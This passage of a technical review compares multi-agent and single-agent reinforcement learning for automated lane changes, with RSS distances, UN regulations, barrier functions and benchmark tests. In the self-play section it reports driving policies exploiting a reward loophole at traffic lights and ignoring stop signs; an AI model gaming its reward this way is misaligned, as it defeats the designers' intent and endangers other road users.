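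In simulation, Yan and Liu tested each policy in 500 merges with three kinds of surrounding traffic and averaged the results over the five seeds. "Equilibrium" vehicles in the table use the policy from joint training. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolts.

| Surrounding traffic | Ego vehicle trained | Collisions per 500 | Closest distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
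|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Together | 0 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium | Alone | 0 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 3.01 | 11.22 |
| IDM | Together | 0 | 13.6 | 5.7 | 0.58 | 2.26 |
| IDM | Alone | 0 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 2.98 | 9.76 |
| Constant speed | Together | 15.4 | 25.8 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Constant speed | Alone | 15.6 | 11.5 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 1.12 |

Neither policy crashed when the other vehicles could react. When those vehicles ignored the ego vehicle and held a constant speed, the averages correspond to 77 crashes in 2,500 runs for joint training and 78 for single-agent training. Joint training therefore made no measurable difference to the collision rate in either simulated condition. Both policies slowed to about 2 m/s in the constant-speed traffic.

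The jointly trained policy was much smoother. But the reward penalised acceleration in both versions, so a well-trained policy should not average 3 m/s² in a merge. Yan and Liu attribute this to single-agent training's tendency to overfit, meaning that the policy adapts too closely to the situations in its training. Another possible explanation is that each run gave the single-agent network the experience of one vehicle instead of nine. Training a single-agent policy on nine times as many runs would help to separate these explanations. In IDM traffic, which was used in its training, the policy trained alone was also 70% faster and kept slightly more distance.

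### The result on recorded traffic

Jointly trained policies had fewer collisions only in Yan and Liu's test on recordings of Interstate 80 in California. In that test, the ego vehicle replaced a human driver in 100 merges.

| Ego vehicle | Collisions per 100 | Closest distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, as recorded | 0 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 1.13 | 2.63 |
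| Policy trained alone | 3.6 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 1.73 | 4.07 |
| Policy trained together | 0 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

If the figures are again averages over five seeds, the policy trained alone crashed 18 times in 500 runs. Yan and Liu do not report the number of crashes for each seed, so one poor training run could account for many of them.

The paper does not state whether the recorded vehicles could react. It contrasts this test with one in which computer programs control the other vehicles, and it identifies the surrounding cars by their dataset numbers, so the test was most likely a log replay. In a log replay, a lag vehicle follows its recorded path even if the ego vehicle is in the way.

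In a replay, a driver who would have braked instead drives into the ego vehicle. Some of the single-agent policy's 18 crashes may have happened this way. The policy had trained among IDM drivers, who brake when someone cuts in, so these crashes would make it look more dangerous than it is. The jointly trained policy's lack of crashes would then mean that it found gaps it could enter without the driver behind making more room than in the recording. That skill is useful, but the test could not show whether the policy handles other drivers' reactions well.

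The recorded drivers had also already reacted to the human who actually merged. If one of them slowed to let that person in, the gap opens in the replay whatever the ego vehicle does. The human drivers' zero is a weak standard for comparison because the recordings show merges that people completed.

The two policies crashed equally often in constant-speed traffic, which, like the recorded Interstate 80 traffic, does not react to other vehicles. The lack of reaction therefore cannot by itself explain why their crash rates differed on Interstate 80. Recorded drivers speed up and slow down, and the smoother policy may have adjusted to this better, but Yan and Liu did not test that explanation.

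### Two more direct comparisons

Gujgiczer and Szabó (2026), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection*, compare training a policy alone with training policies together at a junction, where the policy controls only speed. They first trained one vehicle among IDM drivers with a deep Q-network, which learns a score for each action. The vehicle learned to accelerate through the junction as fast as possible and avoided a collision in 55 of 100 test runs, partly because the IDM drivers slowed down for it.

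The researchers then gave this policy to all four vehicles at the junction. None of them gave way, and only 12% of runs were free of collisions. Four vehicles trained together with the same algorithm avoided collisions in 17% of runs, but a difference of five runs in a hundred could easily be chance. The jointly trained vehicles still drove selfishly, even though each received the average of all four rewards. Gujgiczer and Szabó suspect that the reward for speed was too large compared with the reward for arriving.

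Their later multi-agent policies did much better. The best avoided collisions in 81% of runs, and an average of 3.14 of the four vehicles reached their destinations. But that policy also had a different learning algorithm, new reward weights and a training programme that became harder in stages, and no single-agent policy received all of these changes. The programme's first stage trained one vehicle alone among IDM and MOBIL drivers, so the best result came from single-agent training followed by joint training. Another version avoided collisions in 62% of runs, but only 2.05 vehicles arrived on average, because the vehicles had learned to stay out of the junction in some situations.

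*DriveZero* (2026) describes a larger comparison, for driving in general. The single-agent version trained among recorded and IDM vehicles. The other version used self-play, a form of multi-agent training in which copies of the current policy also drove up to ten of the vehicles around the ego vehicle. The self-play variants had twice as many training updates (4,800 against 2,400) and averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 points across six simulated tests. The paper describes these results as comparable to the single-agent version's, with no consistent advantage. The scores cover whole drives, so they might not show a difference in dense merges.

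None of these comparisons shows that training several vehicles together makes lane changes safer in general. Interstate 80 was the only setting where policies trained together clearly had fewer collisions than policies trained alone, and the other vehicles there probably could not react.

### Self-play on a large scale

Other researchers have shown that self-play can work well, but they do not claim that it beats single-agent training. The best-known system is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). According to *SPACeR* (2025), Gigaflow showed that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies. The method needs no recordings of human drivers, and the surrounding traffic becomes more skilled as the learner improves.

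Self-play also exposes a policy to situations that are rare in recordings. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a vehicle that starts close to the edge of the road. A policy trained by self-play slows down and steers back to its lane, while one trained to imitate human drivers steers too little and leaves the road. According to the paper, a policy often gets into such positions during self-play, whereas expert drivers rarely do. This advantage over imitation comes from trial and error, so a single vehicle trained that way would also stray to the edge of the road and could learn to recover.

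Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way on the map of a real city where they hope to use them. The policies performed worse than Gigaflow on two simulated benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax. Sisask and colleagues trace the difference to the policies exploiting a loophole in the reward at traffic lights and having no incentive to stop at stop signs.

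The stop signs illustrate a general weakness of self-play. If none of the copies stops, each learns to cope with others that drive through, and traffic may run smoothly without the stop rule, but a human driver on the crossing road still relies on it. The same problem could arise at a merge, where copies may settle on letting the ramp vehicle in first while human drivers on the motorway assume it will wait.

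### Unfamiliar partners

According to *SPACeR*, one of the main challenges in using self-play on real roads is that policies maximising their reward may drift from human behaviour, act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

Yan and Liu's simulations give some idea of how a jointly trained policy performs among drivers other than its copies. When IDM drivers replaced the copies, the policy's average speed fell from 11.0 to 5.7 m/s, its closest distance shrank from 40.7 to 13.6 metres, and its jerk rose ninefold, but it did not crash. Unfamiliarity explains only part of this decline, because the copies were also easier to merge with. The policy trained alone kept twice as much distance among the copies, which were new to it, as among the IDM drivers it had trained with.

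Gujgiczer and Szabó's single-agent policy had the opposite problem: it had learned to rely on IDM drivers slowing down, and it failed among vehicles that did not. Both kinds of training can therefore produce a policy that depends on how the other vehicles behaved in training, and human drivers may behave differently from the vehicles used in either.

One remedy is to vary the training partners. *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses a scheme from Gigaflow in which one network drives every vehicle, but takes as input a set of reward weights chosen at random for each vehicle at the start of a run. The weights may favour speed for one vehicle and comfort for another. Sisask and colleagues confirm that such weights produce the intended variety of driving behaviour. However, all the drivers still share one network and the same way of perceiving the road, so changing the weights does not produce a driver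 who looks away for two seconds or misreads an indicator. Adversarial training widens the range in another way, by rewarding some vehicles for causing trouble.

A second remedy is to add human data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often a self-play policy collides when driving among IDM vehicles and among stand-ins for human drivers.

| Maps used in self-play | Human driving data | Collisions with IDM vehicles | Collisions with human stand-ins |
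|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 22.4% | 23.6% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 25.5% | 28.2% |
| 1,000 | None | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| 50,000 | None | 7.6% | 8.7% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data cut collisions by about a third, and adding three hours cut them by less. Training on more maps helped far more than either, so a policy that drives badly among unfamiliar partners may simply have had too little varied training. But even with 50,000 maps, the policy collided in 8.7% of tests with the human stand-ins and was at fault in 4.9%. These tests cover driving in general, so the rates for lane changes may differ.

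*SPACeR* uses a stronger form of human guidance. During self-play, a vehicle gets an extra reward for acting as a large model of human-like driving predicts a person would. This should discourage strange conventions. But if the model learned from ordinary recordings, it has the same problem as the 1,000 encounters described earlier, because those recordings mostly contain merges that people judged safe enough to attempt.

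*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on the map of a city for which the researchers have no recordings of local drivers. It also describes human-like behaviour as a key challenge for self-play. A map shows where lanes and junctions are but not how readily local drivers let another car in, so a policy cannot learn this from self-play on the map alone.

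### Cooperation by radio

Vehicles that can communicate have less need to guess what the others will do. Zhou and colleagues' automated vehicles exchange information with their neighbours. In Das and Won's system, a roadside unit also sends each automated vehicle the traffic density and average speed in every lane. Bi and colleagues' global network requires the observations of all the automated vehicles for every decision. If the lag vehicle belongs to such a system, it can agree to make room before the ego vehicle moves.

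The benefit depends on how many vehicles take part. If 10% of vehicles, spread at random through the traffic, have compatible radios, the lag vehicle will have a radio in about one merge in ten. In the other nine, the ego vehicle must still judge the lag vehicle's driver from how the vehicle moves. Das and Won's results are consistent with this, since their system's collision rate fell by 62.5% as the share of learning vehicles rose from 10% to 60%, and all three methods they tested were unstable at low shares.

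Fewer collisions at higher shares of learning vehicles do not prove that cooperation was the cause. Each added learning vehicle replaced a simulated human driver that Das and Won had deliberately made imperfect, so there were also fewer poor drivers. Their version of Zhou and colleagues' method had radio links too, but its collision rate fell by only 12.2%. Das and Won's policy also receives each neighbour's "driver imperfection" as an input, which a simulator can supply directly but a real car would have to estimate from how the neighbour drives.

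Mu and colleagues use radio links to form platoons of automated vehicles that follow one another closely. The vehicle in front transmits its acceleration, so the one behind can respond sooner than it could by measuring the gap. An automated vehicle behind a human driver receives no such signal and uses ordinary adaptive cruise control. In a simulation with 24 vehicles, three of them automated, 21% of the automated vehicles joined a platoon under the learned policy, compared with 10% under MOBIL. With 12 automated vehicles, the shares were 72% and 52%.

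Platooning could also make merging harder for other drivers, because closely spaced vehicles leave fewer gaps. Mu and colleagues reward a vehicle for following other connected vehicles and for keeping a safe distance, but not for letting a human driver in from a ramp.

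## Safety limits around a policy, and tests against uncooperative drivers

A separate program can check each action a policy chooses and block any that would leave too little distance to another vehicle. The policy can then stay simple and do without a model of human drivers, because if it misjudges the driver behind, the program is meant to make it wait. This is the strongest argument against modelling drivers' reactions, and it applies equally to planners and learned policies. However, the distances usually chosen already assume that the driver behind will brake.

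### A distance for the worst reasonable case

The best-known set of such limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They turn a few common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. For two vehicles travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is

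$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\,\rho+\tfrac12\,a\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a)^2}{2\,b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and a negative result counts as zero. The formula covers an unlucky sequence of events. The front vehicle suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$. The driver behind takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, accelerates at $a$ during that time, and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$ until both vehicles have stopped.

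For example, a lag vehicle might be travelling at 25 m/s behind an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. The lag driver takes 1 second to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s². The lag vehicle covers 26 metres during the response and another 91.1 metres while braking from 27 m/s. The ego vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 26 + 91.1 − 25, or about 92 metres.

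Only about 12 of those metres cover the difference in speed. If the ego vehicle held 20 metres per second, the lag vehicle would come 6 metres closer during the response and another 6 metres closer while slowing to the same speed. The other 80 metres allow for an emergency stop by the ego vehicle. This allowance is needed even though the ego vehicle controls its own brakes, because the vehicle ahead may stop and force it to brake.

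With the same values, the ego vehicle must also stay 42 metres behind a leader travelling at 25 metres per second. Including the space needed behind it, a five-metre car therefore needs a gap of about 140 metres. The dense traffic in the theory section had gaps of 37.5 metres. If gaps follow an exponential distribution with that average, about one in 41 is long enough, and one would pass the ego vehicle roughly every six minutes, which is too long to wait on a ramp. At 3 metres per second, the values require 6.6 metres at each end of the car, but the gaps in Saxena and colleagues' main tests were at most 3 metres.

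This distance depends heavily on the chosen values. It falls from 92 metres to 47 if the lag driver also brakes at 8 m/s², and rises to 117 if the designer assumes the ego vehicle can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between covering more cases and letting traffic flow, and want regulators to set the values.

Given the values, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a driver who always responds as required never hits the vehicle in front, provided that vehicle brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$ and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a computer-checked proof, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which covers travel along the lane but not the sideways movement of a lane change. The proof carries over to code compiled from the verified model, so developers can check whether simulated cars violate the model.

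### Which vehicle has to respond

RSS assigns each driver a duty to react and lets the others rely on it, although it is sometimes taken for a rule that ignores other drivers' reactions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly reject such a rule, which would require a gap so large that everyone else could continue undisturbed. They call it over-cautious because the automated vehicle would block traffic.

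Two vehicles can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it. RSS therefore assigns the duty to respond according to which of the two distances became unsafe last. Suppose the lag vehicle is 20 metres behind in the next lane, well inside the 92-metre limit. The situation becomes dangerous when the ego vehicle moves towards that lane, so the ego vehicle must stop doing so, and the lag driver has no duty to brake. If the lag vehicle is 100 metres behind, the lane change is acceptable. If the lag vehicle later comes too close, its driver must brake.

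The sideways limit works like the one along the road. Suppose the ego vehicle drifts towards the lag vehicle's lane at 0.5 metres per second. If the calculation allows each vehicle a 1-second response, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², and adds a 10-centimetre margin, the safe distance between their sides is 1.13 metres. Cars 1.8 metres wide in the middle of 3.5-metre lanes are 1.7 metres apart, so the ego vehicle can drift 57 centimetres before it must respond. If it responds at once, it stops 12 centimetres short of the line. If it keeps drifting for the full second, it ends up 38 centimetres over the line. RSS therefore allows the probing described earlier, but the ego vehicle cannot complete the merge until the lag driver has opened a long enough gap.

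RSS also accounts for priority where one road joins another. A vehicle without priority may still enter if the vehicle with priority can stop in time, so this limit also depends on another driver braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this permission to enter crucial in dense traffic.

### What official rules expect of the lag driver

Two United Nations regulations state this expectation in numbers. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering systems, including those that change lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. The driver must keep hold of the wheel, and the car may reach the lane line only 3 to 5 seconds after the indicator comes on. At that moment, the lag vehicle must be at least this far behind:

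$$S_{\text{critical}}=(v_r-v_e)\,t_B+\frac{(v_r-v_e)^2}{2a}+v_e\,t_G$$

Here $v_r$ is the lag vehicle's speed and $v_e$ is the ego vehicle's. The lag driver brakes at $a=3$ m/s² after a delay of $t_B=0.4$ seconds. The first two terms give how much the gap shrinks before the speeds match, as in the theory section. The last term leaves a gap of $t_G=1$ second of travel between the vehicles.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive the car themselves on motorways, at up to 130 km/h. The system should aim not to make the lag driver slow down, especially when the lane change is not urgent. If traffic makes some braking necessary, the limit is again 3 m/s². The lag driver gets 0.4 seconds before having to brake if the system has had the approaching vehicle in full view for at least a second of the automated car's sideways movement, and 1.4 seconds otherwise.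 The lag driver may have to brake harder, at up to 3.7 m/s², during a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the automated car brings itself to safety after a serious failure or when its driver does not take over.

The table applies these rules to the same two vehicles, at 25 and 20 metres per second.

| Rule | Lag driver's braking (m/s²) | Braking starts after (s) | Time gap kept (s) | Distance needed (m) |
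|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 79 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 26 |
| No. 157, lag vehicle in full view | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 26 |
| No. 157, otherwise | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 31 |
| No. 157, minimum risk, most permissive case | 3.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 13 |
| No. 157, minimum risk, strictest case | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30 |
| RSS with the values above | 4.0 | 1.0 | none | 92 |

The UN distances are much shorter than the RSS one, even though they assume gentler braking by the lag driver, because their basic calculation leaves out an emergency stop by the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle entered 26 metres ahead and immediately braked at 8 m/s², a lag driver who took 1 second to respond would have to brake at almost 12 m/s² to stop in time, which is beyond an ordinary car. However, Regulation No. 157 does require the system to consider its own acceleration or deceleration when assessing whether a situation is critical.

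Driver models can differ widely in how hard they brake for the same gap. With the "normal" parameters used earlier, an IDM driver would brake at about 11 m/s² when a slower vehicle enters 26 metres ahead, while the UN formula assumes braking at 3 m/s². A policy trained among IDM drivers can therefore learn to avoid lane changes that the regulations permit.

Regulation No. 79 also caps the lag vehicle's speed in the formula at 130 km/h, which matters on roads without a speed limit. If the ego vehicle travels at 100 km/h and the lag vehicle at 180 km/h, the formula uses 130 km/h and gives a critical distance of 43 metres. At that distance, the lag driver would have to brake at more than 7 m/s² to avoid a collision.

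Sensor range also limits when a car may change lanes. Under Regulation No. 79, the sensors must detect a motorcycle approaching from at least 55 metres behind. A car with only that range may not normally change lanes below about 85 km/h, because a vehicle doing 130 km/h could arrive from beyond it. Regulation No. 157 requires more caution. If the system detects no approaching vehicle, it must assume that one is just out of range and travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. At 100 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit, the ego vehicle therefore needs to detect vehicles at least 81 metres behind.

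Manufacturers and regulators have disagreed about these distances. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Germany proposed letting manufacturers use their own formula under Regulation No. 79, arguing that the existing one requires gaps that do not usually occur in some traffic. The objection is reasonable, because at equal speeds one second in front and one behind add up to the 55-metre gap from the theory section. According to the same site, the UN working party had long been divided over changes to these provisions and asked Germany and the Netherlands for a revised text. In 2021 the working party adopted other amendments but left out a proposed tolerance in the paragraph that contains the formula.

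The formula above comes from the 03 series of Regulation No. 79, which took effect in October 2018. In 2026 the working party was still correcting the 02, 03 and 04 series, and a 2025 annex from the Council of the EU lists the 04 series as the version to apply. The lane-change provisions described here for Regulation No. 157 are in its 01 series, which took effect in January 2023. Under Regulation No. 171, which covers newer driver-assistance systems, the driver remains responsible for controlling the car, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

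Another standard, IEEE 2846, lists the kinds of assumptions that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake and how long they take to respond. It does not set values for these assumptions, so it does not specify how hard the lag driver should be assumed to brake.

### Barrier functions

A controller that checks a safe distance only when the vehicle reaches it may then have to act abruptly. A control barrier function spreads the correction over time. The designer chooses a function $H$ of the vehicles' positions and speeds that is positive in safe situations and zero at the limit. The controller then chooses only actions for which

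$$\frac{dH}{dt}\ge-\alpha(H)$$

where $\alpha$ is zero at the limit and increases with $H$. Far from the limit, $H$ may fall quickly, but at the limit it may not fall at all. If the vehicle starts in a safe situation and can always meet this condition, it stays safe.

For example, let $H$ be the distance $s$ to the lag vehicle minus 5 metres, and let $\alpha(H)=0.5H$ per second. The vehicles may then close at up to 10 metres per second when they are 25 metres apart, but at only 5 metres per second when they are 15 metres apart. If they reach 15 metres while closing at 5 metres per second, the closing speed must immediately start falling at 2.5 m/s². If the lag driver holds speed, the ego vehicle has to accelerate at 2.5 m/s². If the lag driver brakes at 2 m/s², the ego vehicle needs only 0.5 m/s², but if the lag driver accelerates at 2 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 4.5 m/s², which many cars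 cannot manage at motorway speed.

A worst-case barrier must hold for the most hostile response the designer allows, so it blocks the lane change unless the ego vehicle can provide the full 4.5 m/s². It does this even if hardly any drivers accelerate in that situation. Allowing for the worst case therefore brings back the freezing problem, but for a different reason.

Quan and colleagues put the predicted response into the constraint. Their constant-speed baseline matches the middle case in this example, not the worst one. Around the lag vehicle they draw an ellipse that the ego vehicle must stay out of:

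$$H=\frac{\Delta X^2}{r_a^2}+\frac{\Delta Y^2}{r_b^2}-1$$

where $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$ are the distances between the vehicles along and across the ego vehicle's heading, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ set the ellipse's length and width.

The controller applies the barrier condition twice, first to the present positions and then to a simulation of both vehicles a short time ahead. In the simulation, the ego vehicle steers towards the target lane at constant speed, and the lag vehicle responds according to the variant of the IDM described earlier. The controller finds when $H$ is smallest and restricts the present action so that this minimum does not fall too fast. It can therefore block a manoeuvre that is safe now but would leave too little space later. It can also permit one that becomes safe because the lag driver is likely to make room, and Quan and colleagues report such cases in simulation.

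They also prepare for a wrong prediction. Once the lag driver should be reacting, the controller compares predicted and observed speeds to estimate the error in the predicted acceleration. The remaining error is at most

$$\left(\delta_b-\frac{\delta_L}{\lambda}\right)e^{-\lambda t}+\frac{\delta_L}{\lambda}$$

where $\delta_b$ is the largest possible error, $\delta_L$ the fastest it can change, $\lambda$ the speed of the estimator and $t$ the time since the reaction should have begun. With an initial error of up to 3 m/s², changes of up to 1 m/s³ and $\lambda=2$ per second, the bound falls from 3 to about 0.8 m/s² after 1 second. The controller also repeats the simulation with several settings for when the driver starts to react.

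This design accounts only for uncertainty about an IDM driver, who never refuses to give way. A designer could raise $\delta_b$ to cover a driver who refuses, but the controller would then have to be almost as cautious as one with a worst-case barrier for the first second, when the decision matters most.

### A stress test with forced lane changes

Calculations like these show what a limit guarantees if its assumptions hold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when neighbouring vehicles behave badly. They trained a single ego vehicle in CARLA with a deep Q-network and compared several ways of keeping it safe. The simplest check, proposed by Mirchevska and colleagues in 2018, picks the highest-scoring action that keeps a safe distance.

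Yan and colleagues' own method uses 11 networks but is still single-agent learning, because they all control the same vehicle. The first network chooses among speeding up, holding speed, slowing down and changing lanes. If its choice fails the safety check, a second network, trained without that action, chooses among the other three. If that choice fails too, a third network chooses between the last two.

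The table shows the share of runs without a collision, first in ordinary traffic and then in traffic where neighbours sometimes forced their way into the ego vehicle's lane.

| Method | Two lanes, ordinary | Two lanes, forced | Merging, ordinary | Merging, forced | Exiting, ordinary | Exiting, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 8.6% | 5.0% | 97.3% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 27.5% |
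| Learned penalty for unsafe actions | 96.9% | 37.9% | 57.1% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 64.2% |
| IDM takes over when unsafe | 89.1% | 78.1% | 48.2% | 85.3% | 97.8% | 75.1% |
| Simple safe-distance check | 100% | 38.0% | 100% | 89.7% | 99.7% | 66.6% |
| Same check, revised lane rules | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 88.5% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% | 92.7% |

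In ordinary two-lane traffic, a policy that crashed in more than 90% of runs never crashed once the simple check was added, which strongly supports putting limits around a simple policy. When neighbours forced lane changes, the policy with this check still collided in 62% of runs, compared with 7.1% for Yan and colleagues' method. On a road with more lanes, their method had no collisions in ordinary traffic but collided in 13.4% of runs with forced lane changes, although its average speed fell only from 7.3 to 6.7 metres per second. Their conclusion that the method stays collision-free in use therefore applies only to ordinary traffic.

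Most of the improvement in the two-lane test came from how the check handles vehicles near a lane line. The revised rules compare a vehicle straddling the line with traffic in both lanes. They also let the ego vehicle return to its old lane partway through a change if the vehicle behind is further away there. Adding these rules to the simple check, without the 11 networks, raised its collision-free share from 38.0% to 87.5%. Removing them from the full method lowered its share from 92.9% to 37.7%. The original check seems to have failed largely because it poorly defined which vehicles were in the way, and most of the improvement did not require a model of other drivers' intentions.

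Blocking unsafe actions could also keep the car from reaching its exit, so collision rate alone is not enough to judge these methods. In the ordinary exit test, the simple check avoided collisions in 99.7% of runs, but the car reached its exit in only 42.3%. With Yan and colleagues' method, it reached the exit in 80.2%. Handing control to the IDM avoided collisions in 97.8% of runs, close to the best rate, but the car almost never left the motorway.

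The exact figures are unreliable. Two methods crashed less often in some tests with forced lane changes than in the ordinary versions. When the IDM took over, for example, the share of merging runs without a collision rose from 48.2% in ordinary traffic to 85.3% with forced lane changes. Yan and colleagues report separate training results for the two kinds of traffic, so each figure probably reflects a different trained policy, and chance differences between those policies may be large. Their method had no recorded collisions while training in two-lane traffic with forced lane changes, yet it crashed in 7.1% of the test runs. They do not explain the difference.

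### How artificial the adversary is

The hostile neighbours in this test are simple programs that may force their way across from the adjacent lane, each at most once per run, once the ego vehicle comes within a set distance. The probability is 1 in 9 for an "aggressive" neighbour, 1 in 27 for a "cautious" one and zero for a "normal" one. If the three types are equally common and each neighbour gets one chance, the average is about 5%, and twelve close neighbours would produce at least one forced lane change in about 46% of runs. The simple check failed in 62% of runs, so either the simulator gives each neighbour repeated chances or many of the crashes had another cause, such as a badly trained policy.

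The trigger distance is 0, 5 or 10 metres. The cars are 5 metres long, so if the simulator measures between their centres, a neighbour triggered at 5 metres moves across while still alongside the ego vehicle. With cars 2 metres wide in 3.5-metre lanes, a neighbour moving sideways at 1 metre per second makes contact after 1.5 seconds. If both cars start level and at the same speed, full braking at 6 m/s² puts the ego vehicle 6.75 metres behind the neighbour in that time, which is just enough to avoid contact. The ego vehicle can therefore avoid a collision in principle, but only if it reacts almost at once and has room behind it.

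The check itself can prevent this escape, because its table of permitted actions does not allow slowing down when the vehicle behind is too close. If the vehicles ahead and behind are both too close and the adjacent lane is blocked, the only permitted action is to hold speed, which the table lists as safe even though the ego vehicle may be about to hit the car that has just cut in. RSS avoids this conflict by making the driver behind responsible for keeping a distance, which leaves the ego vehicle free to brake for the one ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that if drivers also had to speed up for vehicles approaching from behind, their duties could contradict each other.

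The test was easy in other respects. Surrounding vehicles started at only 5 to 6 metres per second. The ego vehicle could not exceed 10, and it got every vehicle's exact position from the simulator instead of having to detect it. The paper uses one symbol for both the human reaction time in its safe-distance formula and the simulation step, and gives it only one value, 0.125 seconds. If that is the reaction time, the check is based on a lag driver responding about eight times faster than in the RSS example.

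The test also left out the driver who matters most for a lane change, a lag driver who speeds up to close the gap. This driver is dangerous only because the ego vehicle relied on them to yield, whereas a vehicle that cuts in creates the danger itself. The two cases need separate tests, and good results against cut-ins are weak evidence that a policy can handle a lag driver who refuses to yield.

Adversarial training could make the test harder, because neighbouring vehicles that learn to cause collisions would look for weaknesses that a fixed program never reaches. But a vehicle rewarded only for collisions can ram the ego vehicle, and no lane-change policy can prevent that. The adversarial vehicles would therefore have to stay within the braking, acceleration and response times that a safety rule treats as reasonable, so that each crash points to a fault in the ego vehicle's policy.

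Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a more general problem with such tests, which is that a simulator may predict one policy's crash rate correctly and still be wrong about the next policy's. If the new policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulated drivers may carry on as if nothing had happened. Adding a new safety check creates this risk, because the policy may hesitate or turn back halfway across a line in ways that earlier policies did not.

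### When another driver causes the conflict

No limit on the ego vehicle's actions can prevent every collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot escape if one of them steers into it. A car could avoid all such positions only by staying in the car park. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) makes the same point and describes a related method by Althoff and colleagues. The method calculates everywhere that other road users could go, excluding behaviour that would make them solely to blame for a crash. According to the paper, such methods can guarantee that the vehicle will not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds.

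The guarantee therefore covers only collisions that the ego vehicle would cause. Nobody crashes if everyone follows the RSS rules, but if only the ego vehicle follows them, its passengers may still be hurt in a crash that is not its fault. RSS also requires a driver to avoid an accident that someone else would cause, if the driver can do so without causing another. To plan the evasive maneuver, it assumes that the other vehicle will keep its present acceleration, or brake to a stop if it is already braking. This prediction is non-reactive, which is reasonable for a driver who has not noticed the ego vehicle but less so for one who is about to swerve.

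Regulation No. 157 draws a similar line for vehicles that cut in front of the automated car. The system must avoid a collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, that vehicle holds its lower speed, and the time to collision as it enters the lane is more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. This allows 0.35 seconds before braking at 6 m/s². At a difference of 10 metres per second, the system must cope with any such cut-in more than about 12 metres ahead. In Yan and colleagues' test, where the difference was typically 4.5 metres per second or less, it would have to cope with those more than about 3.3 metres ahead. Some of the crashes there may therefore have been ones that a car approved under the regulation should avoid. The paper does not sort its crashes by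 distance, so it is impossible to tell how many.

A large safe distance remains useful even when the lag driver breaks the rule it assumes. Suppose the ego vehicle enters the lane at 20 metres per second and holds that speed, while the lag driver accelerates steadily from 25 at 1 m/s² without ever braking. The vehicles collide after about 9.5 seconds if they start at the RSS distance of 92 metres, but after 3.8 seconds if they start at the UN distance of 26 metres, which is little more than the 3.1 seconds available from 20 metres in the theory section. The ego vehicle can match the other vehicle's speed or move out of its way in 9.5 seconds, but it may still be changing lanes after 3.8. Regulation No. 157 then allows the system to abandon the manoeuvre and steer back, traffic permitting, but another vehicle may already have moved into the space it left.

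## Benchmarks: what changes when the surrounding traffic can react

Most of the experiments described so far used custom traffic setups, so their collision rates are hard to compare. Public benchmarks test every planner on the same scenes with the same scoring rules. The results still depend on how the other vehicles behave, and in many benchmarks those vehicles follow recorded trajectories and cannot respond to the ego vehicle.

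### One merge, three tests

In the earlier example, the ego vehicle changes lanes at 20 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of a lag vehicle travelling at 25. Suppose the human driver in the recording stayed in lane at 20 metres per second and let the lag vehicle pass.

The simplest test measures the average distance between the policy's planned path and the recorded one. The policy that cuts in ends up one lane width, or 3.5 metres, from the human's path. A policy that stays in lane but drives 2 metres per second slower than the human is 8 metres away after 4 seconds, and 4 metres on average. The cut-in therefore scores better on this test.

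In a log replay, the policy drives the ego vehicle, but the lag vehicle keeps to its recorded speed and hits it from behind after 4 seconds. The test records a collision that a real driver could have avoided by braking gently.
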